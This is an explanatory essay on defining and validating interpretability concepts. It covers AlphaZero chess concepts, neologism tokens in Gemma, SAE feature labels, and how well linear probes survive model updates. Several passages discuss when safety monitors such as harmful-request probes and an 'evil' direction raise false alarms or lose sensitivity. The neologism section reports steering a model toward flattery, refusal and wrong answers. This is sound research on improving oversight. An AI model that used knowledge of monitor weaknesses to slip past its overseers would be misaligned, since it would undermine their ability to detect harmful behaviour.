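Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one agent can pass to another to help it with a task. They represent it by a direction v in the network. Given pairs of internal states, one with the concept (z⁺) and one without it (z⁻), they choose the v with the smallest sum of absolute values for which

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ in every pair.

Minimising the sum tends to set most entries of v to zero, which keeps irrelevant information out. Suppose one pair has the states (3, 1) and (1, 1), and another has (4, 2) and (2, 1). The vectors (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 3) both rank the first state of each pair at least 1 above the second. The method prefers (0.5, 0), because its entries add up to 0.5 instead of 3.5. (As printed, the condition also allows a vector of zeros, so a working version has to demand some minimum gap, such as the 1 used here.)

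Nobody could label positions for unknown concepts, so the researchers took the pairs from AlphaZero's search. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many continuations and picks one. The researchers compared each position in the chosen continuation with the position at the same depth in a worse one, and left out comparisons where AlphaZero rated the two about equally. They assumed that a concept that motivated the plan would be consistently stronger along the chosen continuation, or consistently weaker if the plan was to avoid something. To find advanced knowledge, they used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves.

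They first checked the method on concepts people had already labelled. In one layer, the ranking held on 99% of new test cases for concepts describing which pieces were on the board, 92% for a set of strategic themes, and 76% for concepts taken from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. Ten examples were often enough for the concepts about pieces.

#### Teaching another network

The lessons consisted of prototypes, which are positions that exemplify a concept. For a concept visible in a single position, Schut and colleagues took the 2.5% of positions with the highest v·z. For a plan, a position qualified only if v·z was higher for the chosen continuation than for a worse one at every step. They randomly split the prototypes into training and test sets.

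The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training. For each concept, the researchers used the latest version whose top move matched the finished AlphaZero's in fewer than 20% of the prototypes, so the student could play chess but had learned little of the concept. They trained it to match the finished program's move probabilities on the training prototypes, then counted how often the two programs' top moves matched on the test prototypes. For comparison, they trained a student the same way on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

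Students that trained on prototypes improved much more. Schut and colleagues report that 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play.

However, these students also improved more than the comparison students on *random* positions. The prototypes may have been better training material, since the method favours difficult positions and the random ones may not have been as hard. The evidence that the students learned the specific concept is that they gained more on its prototypes than on random positions. Training the comparison students on equally difficult prototypes of another concept would have been a stricter test.

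Most candidate directions were filtered out before the grandmasters were taught any. The teaching stage removed 97.6% of them, and a novelty filter then removed 27.1% of the rest. The novelty filter approximated each direction twice, once from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and once from those in human games, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better approximation. At these rates, about 175 of 10,000 candidates would pass both filters, so the grandmasters' results can't show that a typical direction in a network is teachable.

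#### Four grandmasters

All four grandmasters had won a world title of some kind. Each first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named the concepts or told the players which puzzles belonged together. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

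| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, but the numbers are tiny, and the first player accounts for nearly half of the total gain. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But the standard error should be at least 0.32, given that these changes add up to 11 puzzles. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, which would still pass the usual significance test. A cruder test, which counts only rises and falls, is less favourable, because a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur 11% of the time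 if both were equally likely.

The lack of a control group for the grandmasters is a bigger problem than chance. The study included a comparison with unrelated practice only for the student networks. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's answers, a strong player might start looking for quiet, counterintuitive moves in every puzzle and score higher without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they argue that elite players look for such moves anyway. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

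More grandmasters would have been hard to find, but the study could have included a control with the same four. Each player could have studied AlphaZero's answers for half of the concepts and, in place of the other half, its answers to unrelated positions. If scores rose equally on both halves, the players would have learned AlphaZero's general style, whereas a larger rise on the concepts they had studied would have been evidence that they learned those concepts specifically.

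The players' comments give some idea of what they learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated to that same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four. On another concept, which favoured space over material, a player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected it in a later one. The preprint also reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments before choosing another. These choices counted as errors, so the scores may understate what the players understood.

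Matching AlphaZero's moves is a different skill from recognising a concept. Someone using a feature's definition has to tell examples of the feature from non-examples, but nobody asked the grandmasters to separate puzzles that used a concept from puzzles that didn't.

### A new word for a model

A language model can learn a concept as a new word. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) added a token to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the model. The new token's embedding started as a copy of the one for a neutral word, such as "accurate". Training changed only this embedding, so the model behaved as before whenever the new word was absent.

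Each training prompt was a question followed by a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" stands for the new token. It came with a chosen response, which showed the concept, and a rejected one, which was typical of the model's usual behaviour. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on another model and set out the loss that both studies used. For any response y, let r(y) be the logarithm of its current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is

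−log σ(β[r(chosen) − r(rejected)]) − log σ(β·r(chosen)),

where σ is the function that turns a logistic probe's score into a probability, and β is a constant. The first term falls when the chosen response gains on the rejected one. The second falls when the chosen response becomes more probable in its own right, so training can't succeed merely by making the rejected response less likely. If both values of r are 0, the loss is 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39. With β at 0.2, raising r(chosen) to 5 and lowering r(rejected) to −5 reduces it to 0.44.

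#### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model to explain the word, although the model had never seen a description of it. They asked for synonyms and posed twelve open questions, such as what kind of responses the word described. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one long description.

A fluent description could still be wrong, so they checked each one by plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or description and measured whether the model's answers changed in the same way. The score is the share of the gap closed:

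(result − usual behaviour) / (training examples − usual behaviour).

For example, the model's usual answers had 42.9 sentences on average, and the training examples for "single sentence" had 1.2. An average of 2 sentences would close 40.9/41.7 = 98% of the gap. On 100 new questions, the results were:

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | −1% |
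| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| **Average** | **92%** | **83%** | **25%** |

The new words worked well for everything except long answers. Results for long descriptions varied more. The model used "like" frequently when asked to, but the description of that habit closed less than a third of the gap. The first synonyms did even worse, and their average would be only 15% without "statement", the synonym for "single sentence". Even choosing the best synonym for each concept after the test raised the average to just 39%.

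A plug-in score also measures only one property of the answers. The description of "wrong answer" scored 127%, meaning it produced more extreme errors than the training examples. Its instructions included replying with random words or strings of characters. Such replies are wrong, but someone who read the description would expect gibberish instead of ordinary incorrect answers. Measuring other properties, such as coherence, would reveal the difference.

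#### The word "lack"

In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a word trained on single-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions reduced Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, 65% of the way to a single sentence, even though the synonym had looked like a mistake. When asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma listed three ingredients and the instruction to repeat. The word also shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

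The researchers call such a word a machine-only synonym because it affects models the way the trained word does, though to people the two words seem unrelated. The word may also convey something the obvious label misses. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, notes that asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone.

It is less clear how special "lack" is. "Text", another of Gemma's suggestions in the main experiments, closed 60% of the same gap, while "record" closed none. Many odd words in that position may make the answers shorter. Testing randomly chosen nouns would show how often this happens, providing a baseline like the one shuffled labels provide for explanation scores.

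The learner in a teaching test has to resemble the people or models that will use the definition. If "lack" were a feature's label, it would pass a test with Gemma as the reader but mislead human readers. The learner's ability also matters. When Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples of a concept in the prompt instead of training a word, the large model Gemini 2.5 Pro followed them well, but Gemma fell far short.

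#### How far the word generalises

Park and colleagues trained new words for "short" and "suitable for children" on Mistral 7B, another open model. The word for "short" closed 95.5% of the gap, and the word for "suitable for children" closed 69.2%. Ordinary instructions closed 94.8% and 85.7%, so a new word has little advantage when a good description already exists. Using both words in one prompt reduced their scores to 84.5% and 23.4%. When asked to describe the word for child-friendly answers, the model sometimes invented other words, including "poornessily".

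Hewitt and colleagues' training may be too narrow to teach a new word's full meaning. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) points out that they train the word only inside requests for a certain kind of answer, and only as something the model reads. The newer method also trains the numbers that let the model write the word, and uses several forms of question about the concept. For a feature's definition, "Is this passage about ~c?" would be a useful question, because users mostly need to recognise the concept.

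### From a direction to a word

In these experiments, researchers chose which concepts to teach, such as "short" or "flattery", and had a language model write suitable examples. To find out what a direction means, someone has to generate the examples by steering the model with that direction. They can use the steered answers as the chosen responses and the ordinary answers as the rejected ones, and then ask the model about the resulting word.

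An informal experiment used this method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a direction for "evil", calculated as the model's average state during evil answers minus its average state during normal ones. Steering with the direction seemed to work, since a language-model judge gave the steered answers an average of 92.89 out of 100 for evil. A word trained on the original evil answers behaved as expected. But when the experimenters trained a word on the steered answers and asked the model about it, the summary of its replies was closer to masochistic existential dread.

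That could have been a quirk of how the model describes itself, so the experimenters ran a test that didn't use the word. They asked the model for answers that were dreadful but not evil, and measured how far its internal states pointed along the "evil" direction. The states pointed along it about as strongly as they did for steered answers, yet the judge scored the new answers only 18.71 for evil. A monitor based on this direction would raise false alarms on gloomy but harmless text.

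It isn't purely a "dread" direction either, since answers that were evil but not dreadful also pointed along it, though slightly less. A similar test on a direction for sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please) produced a word that the model described mainly as warmth. Answers that were warm but not sycophantic still scored 55.37 for sycophancy, down from 89.13, so the two were harder to separate. For the third direction, made-up facts, the test produced a word about mysticism, but the judge still counted the mystical answers as made up.

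These results come from one small model. Steering also makes text less coherent, and a new word may come to represent that incoherence along with the concept. The model's description is best treated as a hypothesis, which the experimenters tested with a near negative. For feature 4,117, the method would produce a word for the feature's effect on output, because the word is trained on what the model writes under steering. A word for the inputs that activate the feature would have to be trained on passages that do and don't activate it.

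### Can people use the labels?

Language models do most label testing, so even small studies with human readers are valuable. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on the internal representations that a medical search system uses to match questions with documents. Five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features, each paired with one passage, and rated from 1 to 4 how likely the feature was to be active on that passage. Their average ratings had an AUROC of 0.92 and classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly. In all three errors, the feature was active but the experts expected it to be inactive.

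With 30 passages, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 74% to 97%. Averaging five opinions also removes some individual mistakes, so a single expert might do worse. More importantly, the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the best automatic scores. They also didn't select near negatives, so a label that was too broad could have done well. The result shows that experts can use some of the best labels, but it doesn't show how useful a typical label is.

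The automatic part of the study covers more features. A small medical language model predicted each feature's activity from either a written description or raw examples, ten texts that activated the feature and two that didn't. On the collection used for training, its predictions correlated with the correct answers at 0.44 on average when it read descriptions and 0.31 when it read examples. Descriptions also did better on all five unfamiliar collections. The grandmasters may have managed with examples alone because they were experts who could work out what mattered, so a definition for a wider audience should explain its examples.

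#### Names that people invent independently

Asking people whether a name fits encourages them to accept any plausible one. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, avoided this by having people write names before they saw any. Their company, Guide Labs, had built a library of 33,732 concepts for training a language model. An automatic process grouped millions of short tags into clusters, and a language model named each cluster. The model that named them might have given fluent names to meaningless clusters.

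Nine annotators saw only a list of words for each concept. The list contained words that were unusually common in text tagged with the concept, ranked by

lift = frequency in text with the concept / frequency in all text.

If "rind" made up 0.5% of the words in watermelon passages and 0.01% of all words, its lift would be 50. The annotators named each list and rated how clearly the list formed a single concept. Across 100 concepts, they found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, a borderline one in 27% and nothing coherent in 17%.

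For 34 of the concepts, eight annotators then rated several names against the same list of words, without knowing where each name came from and without rating their own:

| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The low scores for neighbouring concepts are the most useful result, because they show that the annotators weren't approving anything plausible. The advantage over human names is harder to interpret. The language model had seen dozens of tags from each cluster, while the people had only the list of words, so it may have had better evidence rather than better judgment. Nobody in the study used the names to sort new passages, so people who all prefer "watermelon" for a list of words might still disagree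 about whether it applies to the chewing gum.

#### A category discovered by a machine

*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* comes closer to testing whether people can apply a learned concept. The researchers used an algorithm to group small patches of tissue images and found one group strongly associated with their system's predictions of survival. They named it the tumor-adipose feature, after tumour and fat tissue. Two pathologists and three people without pathology training then judged whether each of 200 patches showed the feature.

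The pathologists classified 87.0% and 90.5% of the patches correctly, and the others 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%. So people could recognise a category that a machine had found, and they evidently didn't need specialist training to do it. The study doesn't separate what they had learned from what they could already see, because it didn't test them before they knew about the feature.

The two pathologists also agreed with each other on 93.5% of patches, more often than either agreed with the correct answers. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on only about 80%. The figures imply that both made the same error on 16 of the 200 patches. They had apparently learned the same concept, which differed slightly from the machine's. Annotators can therefore agree with each other and both be wrong, and examining those 16 patches would be a good way to improve the definition.

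### Concepts without a short description

The chess concepts may be the kind Barez and colleagues warned about, for which people have no name. Schut and colleagues found them difficult to label without oversimplifying them. Their best description of one was, roughly, dynamic manoeuvres that span the board. They also concede that it may not be clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. Requiring every usable definition to include a short label would exclude these concepts even if grandmasters could learn them.

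Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that such cases call for new words. Their proposal also applies to concepts that seem familiar. A unit that responds to positive and negative opinions may differ from human sentiment in ways nobody has noticed. Calling it "sentiment" encourages researchers to assume that the two match. A new name, such as "sentiment-M" (M for machine), reminds them to check.

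The paper accepts that people may always be able to describe a concept with existing words, but argues that a long description would be too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat the description every time and could not form words such as "houseboat". This is a good argument for short names, but a new name has no content until someone defines it. For feature 4,117, the name "4,117" would work as well as an invented word if it came with the examples, counterexamples and tests.

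A model can learn a concept that has no familiar name. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Few people could say what such answers have in common. The model produced them in 67% of cases with the new word, compared with 28% with a prompt containing five examples. The word was trained together with words for "short" and "numerical", which may have helped, since some short answers were also more probable. For "short" on its own, the examples worked better than the new word (92% against 74%), so a new word seems most worthwhile when the concept is hard to state.

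Someone whose feature responds to an incoherent mixture could defend a bad label by claiming that the feature tracks a concept people have no word for. A teaching test can check that claim. If learners study 50 examples and still can't predict the feature's activity on new passages, the feature doesn't yet have a usable definition. This doesn't prove that the feature is meaningless, because the failure may lie with the learners, as with the chess concept that one grandmaster didn't pick up.

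A feature can be teachable without tracking a single natural concept. For example, people could easily learn to recognise passages that mention either watermelons or Tuesdays. The lack of a single concept may not matter for a search tool, as long as the definition mentions both topics.

The teaching test can also measure how much the label contributes. One group of learners would receive only the label, another only the examples, a third both, and a fourth the same amount of material about an unrelated feature. If learners with only the examples do as well as those with both, the label is only a convenient name. If learners with only the examples learn nothing but those with both succeed, they need the label to know what to look for, and a poorly worded one would seriously impair their learning.

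## Writing a complete definition and keeping it valid

Someone who finds feature 4,117 in a database should be able to see in one place what its label covers, how often the label fails and what text it has been tested on. The table below is a complete definition for an invented model, with invented numbers. The definition's author raised the activation threshold from 2 to 5 because the feature's activation exceeded 2 on 39% of watercolour passages.

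| Field | Entry for feature 4,117, version 1 | Unsafe if the field is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model and dictionary | Model M, release 1.2, layer 12; SAE with 16,384 features, random seed 7 | Any reuse, because feature 4,117 in another dictionary is unrelated |
| Label | "Watermelon", where English text uses the word. Includes the fruit, the plant, the juice and flavoured products such as chewing gum. Excludes other melons. | Comparing error rates from two people, who may count the gum differently |
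| Positive examples | 60 passages. Share about watermelon: 80% above an activation of 5, 30% from 3 to 5, 10% from 1.5 to 3, none below. Two-thirds of watermelon passages exceed 5. | Treating a weak activation as a sign of watermelon |
| Near negatives | Above 5 on 0 of 300 passages about other melons, 0 of 300 about swimming pools, 3 of 300 about watercolours and 60 of 300 about watercress | Deleting or blocking text, which may remove neighbouring topics |
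| Probe | Linear, highest score of any token, alarm above 0.8. Catches 90% of watermelon passages, with false alarms on 2% of other text. | Running an automatic alarm, because nobody can plan for its errors |
| Known failures | Watercress; *sandía*; 47 of 50 descriptions that avoid the word | Concluding from an inactive feature that a text has no watermelon in it |
| Causal evidence | None claimed | Steering with the feature, or using it to explain an answer |
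| Teaching result | 40 people; 17 points more improvement than the control group | Giving the label to new annotators |
| Data | English web pages and novels; tests on news reports and gardening forums; two independent draws | Running it on chat logs, computer code or Spanish |

Writing "none claimed" in the causal field is better than leaving it blank, because a blank could mean either that nobody tried to remove the feature or that someone tried and nothing happened. Including chewing gum is an arbitrary decision, but two people who follow it will count the same thing.

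The feature and the probe have separate rows because they are different detectors. The probe is the better choice for someone who only wants to find watermelon passages, though the share of its alarms that are correct depends on how common the topic is. If the dictionary had other watermelon features, the definition would also need a discrimination score.

### When a counterexample arrives

Suppose a reader reports that feature 4,117 has an activation of 6.2 on a passage about watermelon snow, snow that algae have turned pink. The passage contains the word "watermelon" but doesn't mention the fruit, plant, juice or flavour, so it is a counterexample to the label. To find out how common such failures are, the author collects 300 random passages in which "watermelon" is part of the name of something else. Many are about watermelon tourmaline, a pink and green gemstone. The author also collects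 300 new passages about the fruit.

| Activation above | Fruit (of 300) | Things named after the fruit (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 294 | 270 |
| 5 | 201 | 168 |
| 8 | 45 | 36 |

Changing the threshold won't help. It worked for watercolours because they activated the feature more weakly than the fruit did, but here raising the threshold lowers both columns together. At a threshold of 8, the feature would miss 85% of the fruit passages and still be active on 12% of the others.

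The author could restrict the label to recipes, which rarely mention snow or gemstones. A user who only searches recipes would lose nothing. A restriction like this is acceptable if people can tell which text it covers without looking at the feature's activations.

Splitting the concept would produce two definitions, one for the fruit and one for things named after it, each with its own examples and error rates. Feature 4,117 doesn't distinguish between the two, so the author would have to find or train detectors that do. Splitting is worth the effort only if someone needs the distinction.

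If none of these options gives the error rates that users need, the author has to withdraw the claim. The evidence favors withdrawing it for general text, because the new passages further suggest that the feature responds more to the word than to the fruit. The author marks version 1 as withdrawn, keeps it on record, and proposes "the word 'watermelon'" as version 2. That label also needs a prediction. For example, the author could predict that the feature will exceed 5 on at least half of new passages containing the word, whatever the word refers to, and on fewer than 15% of new passages that describe the fruit without naming it.

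### Why exceptions need fresh tests

The author could instead have kept version 1 and added "except watermelon snow". Later reports might have led to more exceptions, for the gemstone, a shade of lipstick and a sports mascot. Each exception would have been true, but together they would have turned the label back into a narrative.

Suppose a label fails on 20% of passages, and its author writes an exception for each of the ten failures in a test of 50. The label now scores 50 out of 50 on that test. If each exception covers only the passage that prompted it, the label will still fail on about ten of the next 50 passages. An exception for a whole class, such as "things named after watermelon", could reduce the failures on new text. Both kinds of exception get the same score on the old test, so the author needs new passages to find out whether an exception works more widely.

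The *Case Study* of SAE features in Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging interpretability claims, calls it circular to support a label with the feature's strongest activations, because the label came from those same examples. Corroboration would need an independent method that predicted the concept before anyone looked at the activations. For the same reason, a passage that prompted an exception to the label can't be used as evidence for the revised label.

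Fresh tests can also mislead if the author keeps revising the definition until a version passes. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%. The record should therefore list every version, including those that failed, and the tests should be stricter when there are more attempts. To show a failure rate below 1%, a definition needs about 300 passages without a failure if it is the only version tested, and about 530 if it is one of ten.

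### A different dictionary

Even an accurate definition can stop being valid when someone retrains the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights.

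The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so they paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). They did this once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, the SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

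No one could have told from the explanation scores which features were shared. One feature, labeled as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.865. But its partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

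In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and looked for similar decoder directions. The average chance was about 75%, but few features were close to it. Many reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. The higher figure may partly reflect a smaller dictionary, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger ones.

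The unstable features had less effect on the model's predictions than the stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them. Their labels also mentioned substrings more often (39% against 11%), so a feature for the letters "water" would be typical of this group. But the unstable features were not just noise, because together they covered much the same region of the model's internal space in every run, with each SAE dividing that region differently.

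If a second SAE has no feature matching feature 4,117, the definition can still accurately describe what that one unit does, but the claim that the *model* has a watermelon feature is harder to support. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error, and a definition should likewise include its own feature's stability across seeds.

Reconstruction error can't replace this check. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, training on 5 million tokens gave fairly similar reconstruction, but only 2% of the features had a close match in the reference SAE. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

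#### Dictionaries of different sizes

Changing the size of the dictionary can change which concepts have a feature. To test whether SAEs find a complete set of features, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so it had been missing information. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", but an SAE with 768 had nothing similar.

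A second SAE was trained on the feature directions of the first to test whether features break down further. It rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions from an average of about four components, chosen from a set of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components including scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with E. The components explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown was far from exact. But when GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a feature's components, it picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time.

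The sparsity penalty is one reason such combinations form. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then activates two of them. In a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, it activates only one. Similarly, a small dictionary might represent watermelon as fruit plus summer, while a large one might have separate features for watermelon salads and watermelon farming. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, but their results give no reason to expect a definition written for one dictionary size to hold at another.

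The passages in a definition remain useful even if the feature disappears when the dictionary is replaced. The author can run them through the new dictionary, choose the feature that best separates the positive examples from the near negatives, and test it on held-out passages.

### An updated or different model

Companies also change the model itself. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models and tested the same probes after twelve kinds of update to the models. After quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. After fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, it fell that much in 43% to 54% of cases.

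A small fall in AUROC can accompany a larger fall in sensitivity at a low false-alarm rate. For probes that detected harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.024 across all the updates, but median sensitivity at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the information had usually survived. In a smaller test, realigning the new model's internal states without any labelled examples repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

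Tsatsos (2026) got a more reassuring result in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Probes for unsafe requests still worked when Tsatsos moved them from four base models to their chat versions and to versions trained on a stronger model's reasoning. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by at most 0.03 on the main test set.

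The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Tsatsos tested mainly on XSTest, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, and Duan used the same collection for the most stable of four monitors. That monitor had large drops in only 8% of cases, compared with 57% for a monitor of personal information. How well a probe survives an update therefore seems to depend heavily on the concept, and success with one concept is weak evidence about another. A probe can also keep its faults after an update. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

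After any model update, the author should rerun the definition's stored passages. The author can reuse them because the rerun checks whether the model has changed, and nobody has adjusted the new model to fit them. If the author then changes the threshold or label, the revised definition needs to be tested on fresh passages.

#### Moving to another model

Some methods transfer a probe between separately trained models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 94.8% for a probe transferred from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion, compared with 96.0% for a probe trained directly on the larger model. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one performed close to chance. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tested transfer using only unlabelled text and found that simple probes based on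 the difference between two averages transferred best.

An informal experiment in 2026 tested whether descriptions of features carry over from one model to another. It used 45 SAE features from Qwen2.5-7B and two of Anthropic's systems for describing internal states in words, one built for Qwen and one for Gemma 3 27B. The experimenter fitted a linear map between the two models' states on ordinary sentences and used it to convert each feature's direction in Qwen into a direction in Gemma. The experimenter then had the Gemma system describe the converted direction and compared that description with the Qwen system's description of the original.

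On a scale where identical texts score 1, descriptions of the same feature were 0.16 more similar than descriptions of different features. Mixing each direction with an average Gemma state raised this difference to 0.21. The descriptions kept only some of the meaning. For example, a feature that Neuronpedia labels "food and recipes" became one about preparing mushrooms. The experiment compared descriptions only with each other and didn't test whether they predicted the activity of any feature in either model, so a description moved this way is a suggested label that still needs all the usual tests.

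### New kinds of text

A definition can fail when people start using it on different text, even if the model and dictionary stay the same. According to an old story, Plato defined humans as featherless bipeds, and Diogenes brought him a plucked chicken. Plato then added "with broad flat nails". He could tell that the chicken wasn't human because he already knew humans from examples. His original definition only distinguished humans from the other things he usually met in Athens.

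Thresholds and probes are rules of this kind. If every watermelon in the training text had red flesh, a probe might rely on words such as "red" and miss the yellow-fleshed varieties in a seed catalogue. A person who had studied the examples would probably recognise a yellow watermelon, so the examples are a better guide than the rule when the text changes.

The order in which the author considers new cases can also change the concept. Suppose the author finds citron melons in the seed catalogue, a close relative with hard, pale flesh that people use for jam, and decides to include them. The author then reads about colocynth, a small, bitter desert fruit from the same genus, in a botanical text and includes it too because it is not so different from a citron melon. But hardly anyone who started from the original examples would call a colocynth a watermelon. The author should keep the original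 examples fixed, compare every new case with them instead of with the latest addition, and record each extension as a separate decision.

### Existing reporting schemes

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, automate part of this work with four scores:

- **Clarity:** a language model writes texts from the label, and the score measures how well the feature's activation separates them from ordinary text.
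- **Responsiveness:** a language model rates natural texts for the concept, and the score measures whether texts with the concept activate the feature more strongly than texts without it.
- **Purity:** this uses the same ratings to measure precision, averaged over the possible thresholds.
- **Faithfulness:** the model continues 50 texts while the program amplifies or reverses the feature at several strengths. If 10% of continuations contain the concept with the feature removed and 40% do at the best strength, the score is (0.4 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.33.

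The pattern of scores helps locate a fault. A feature for the expression "under someone's belt" was labelled "belt". This label was close but too broad, so it scored low on clarity but high on responsiveness and purity. A Llama feature with a label about names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna" had a simulation score of 0.77, but its purity was nearly zero because it was also active on the word "is" and on some computer code.

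Puri and colleagues acknowledge that the faithfulness score doesn't measure whether the altered text is still readable, and that it works poorly for features that suppress a concept. The four scores also don't measure whether people can learn the concept or whether another SAE would find the feature.

Mechanistic Validity is broader and divides the evidence into five kinds of validity, with criteria such as whether a feature reappears under a new seed, whether anyone has ruled out rival labels, and what activation counts as "on". It gives no overall score because two claims with the same score can rest on very different evidence (*Design Principles*). Its case study rates SAE features as weak on all five kinds and places most of them at the lowest level, "Proposed".

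Under the framework, a claim is only as strong as its weakest kind of evidence. This is sensible if the claim needs all five kinds. Feature 4,117's definition includes no causal claim, so a lack of causal evidence shouldn't count against its use as a search tool. The case study's verdicts are also mostly words such as "weak" and "partial", so a user can't tell from them how many false alarms to expect. *FADE* is more useful for screening many labels, and Mechanistic Validity for checking what a definition leaves out.

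### What a definition costs

EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that writing labels with GPT-4o mini would cost $160 per million features, and that scoring each label on five passages would add $125. At that rate, scoring each label on 70 passages would cost about $1,750 per million features. Evaluating a label with *FADE* costs 3 or 4 cents per feature by Puri and colleagues' estimates, mostly for computing, at an assumed $1 per processor-hour.

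For the full definition of feature 4,117, most of the cost is people's time. Someone has to check about 1,400 passages, which takes about 12 hours at 30 seconds each. The teaching test takes an hour from each of 40 people, and the author might need another eight hours to design the tests and write up the results. At $30 an hour, these 60 hours cost $1,800. This is a rough estimate, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to change the comparison:

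| Work | Cost per feature | Cost for 34 million features |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic label | $0.00016 | $5,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing on 70 passages | $0.00175 | $60,000 |
| *FADE* evaluation | $0.03 to $0.04 | $1.0 to $1.4 million |
| Full definition with human learners | $1,800 | $61 billion |

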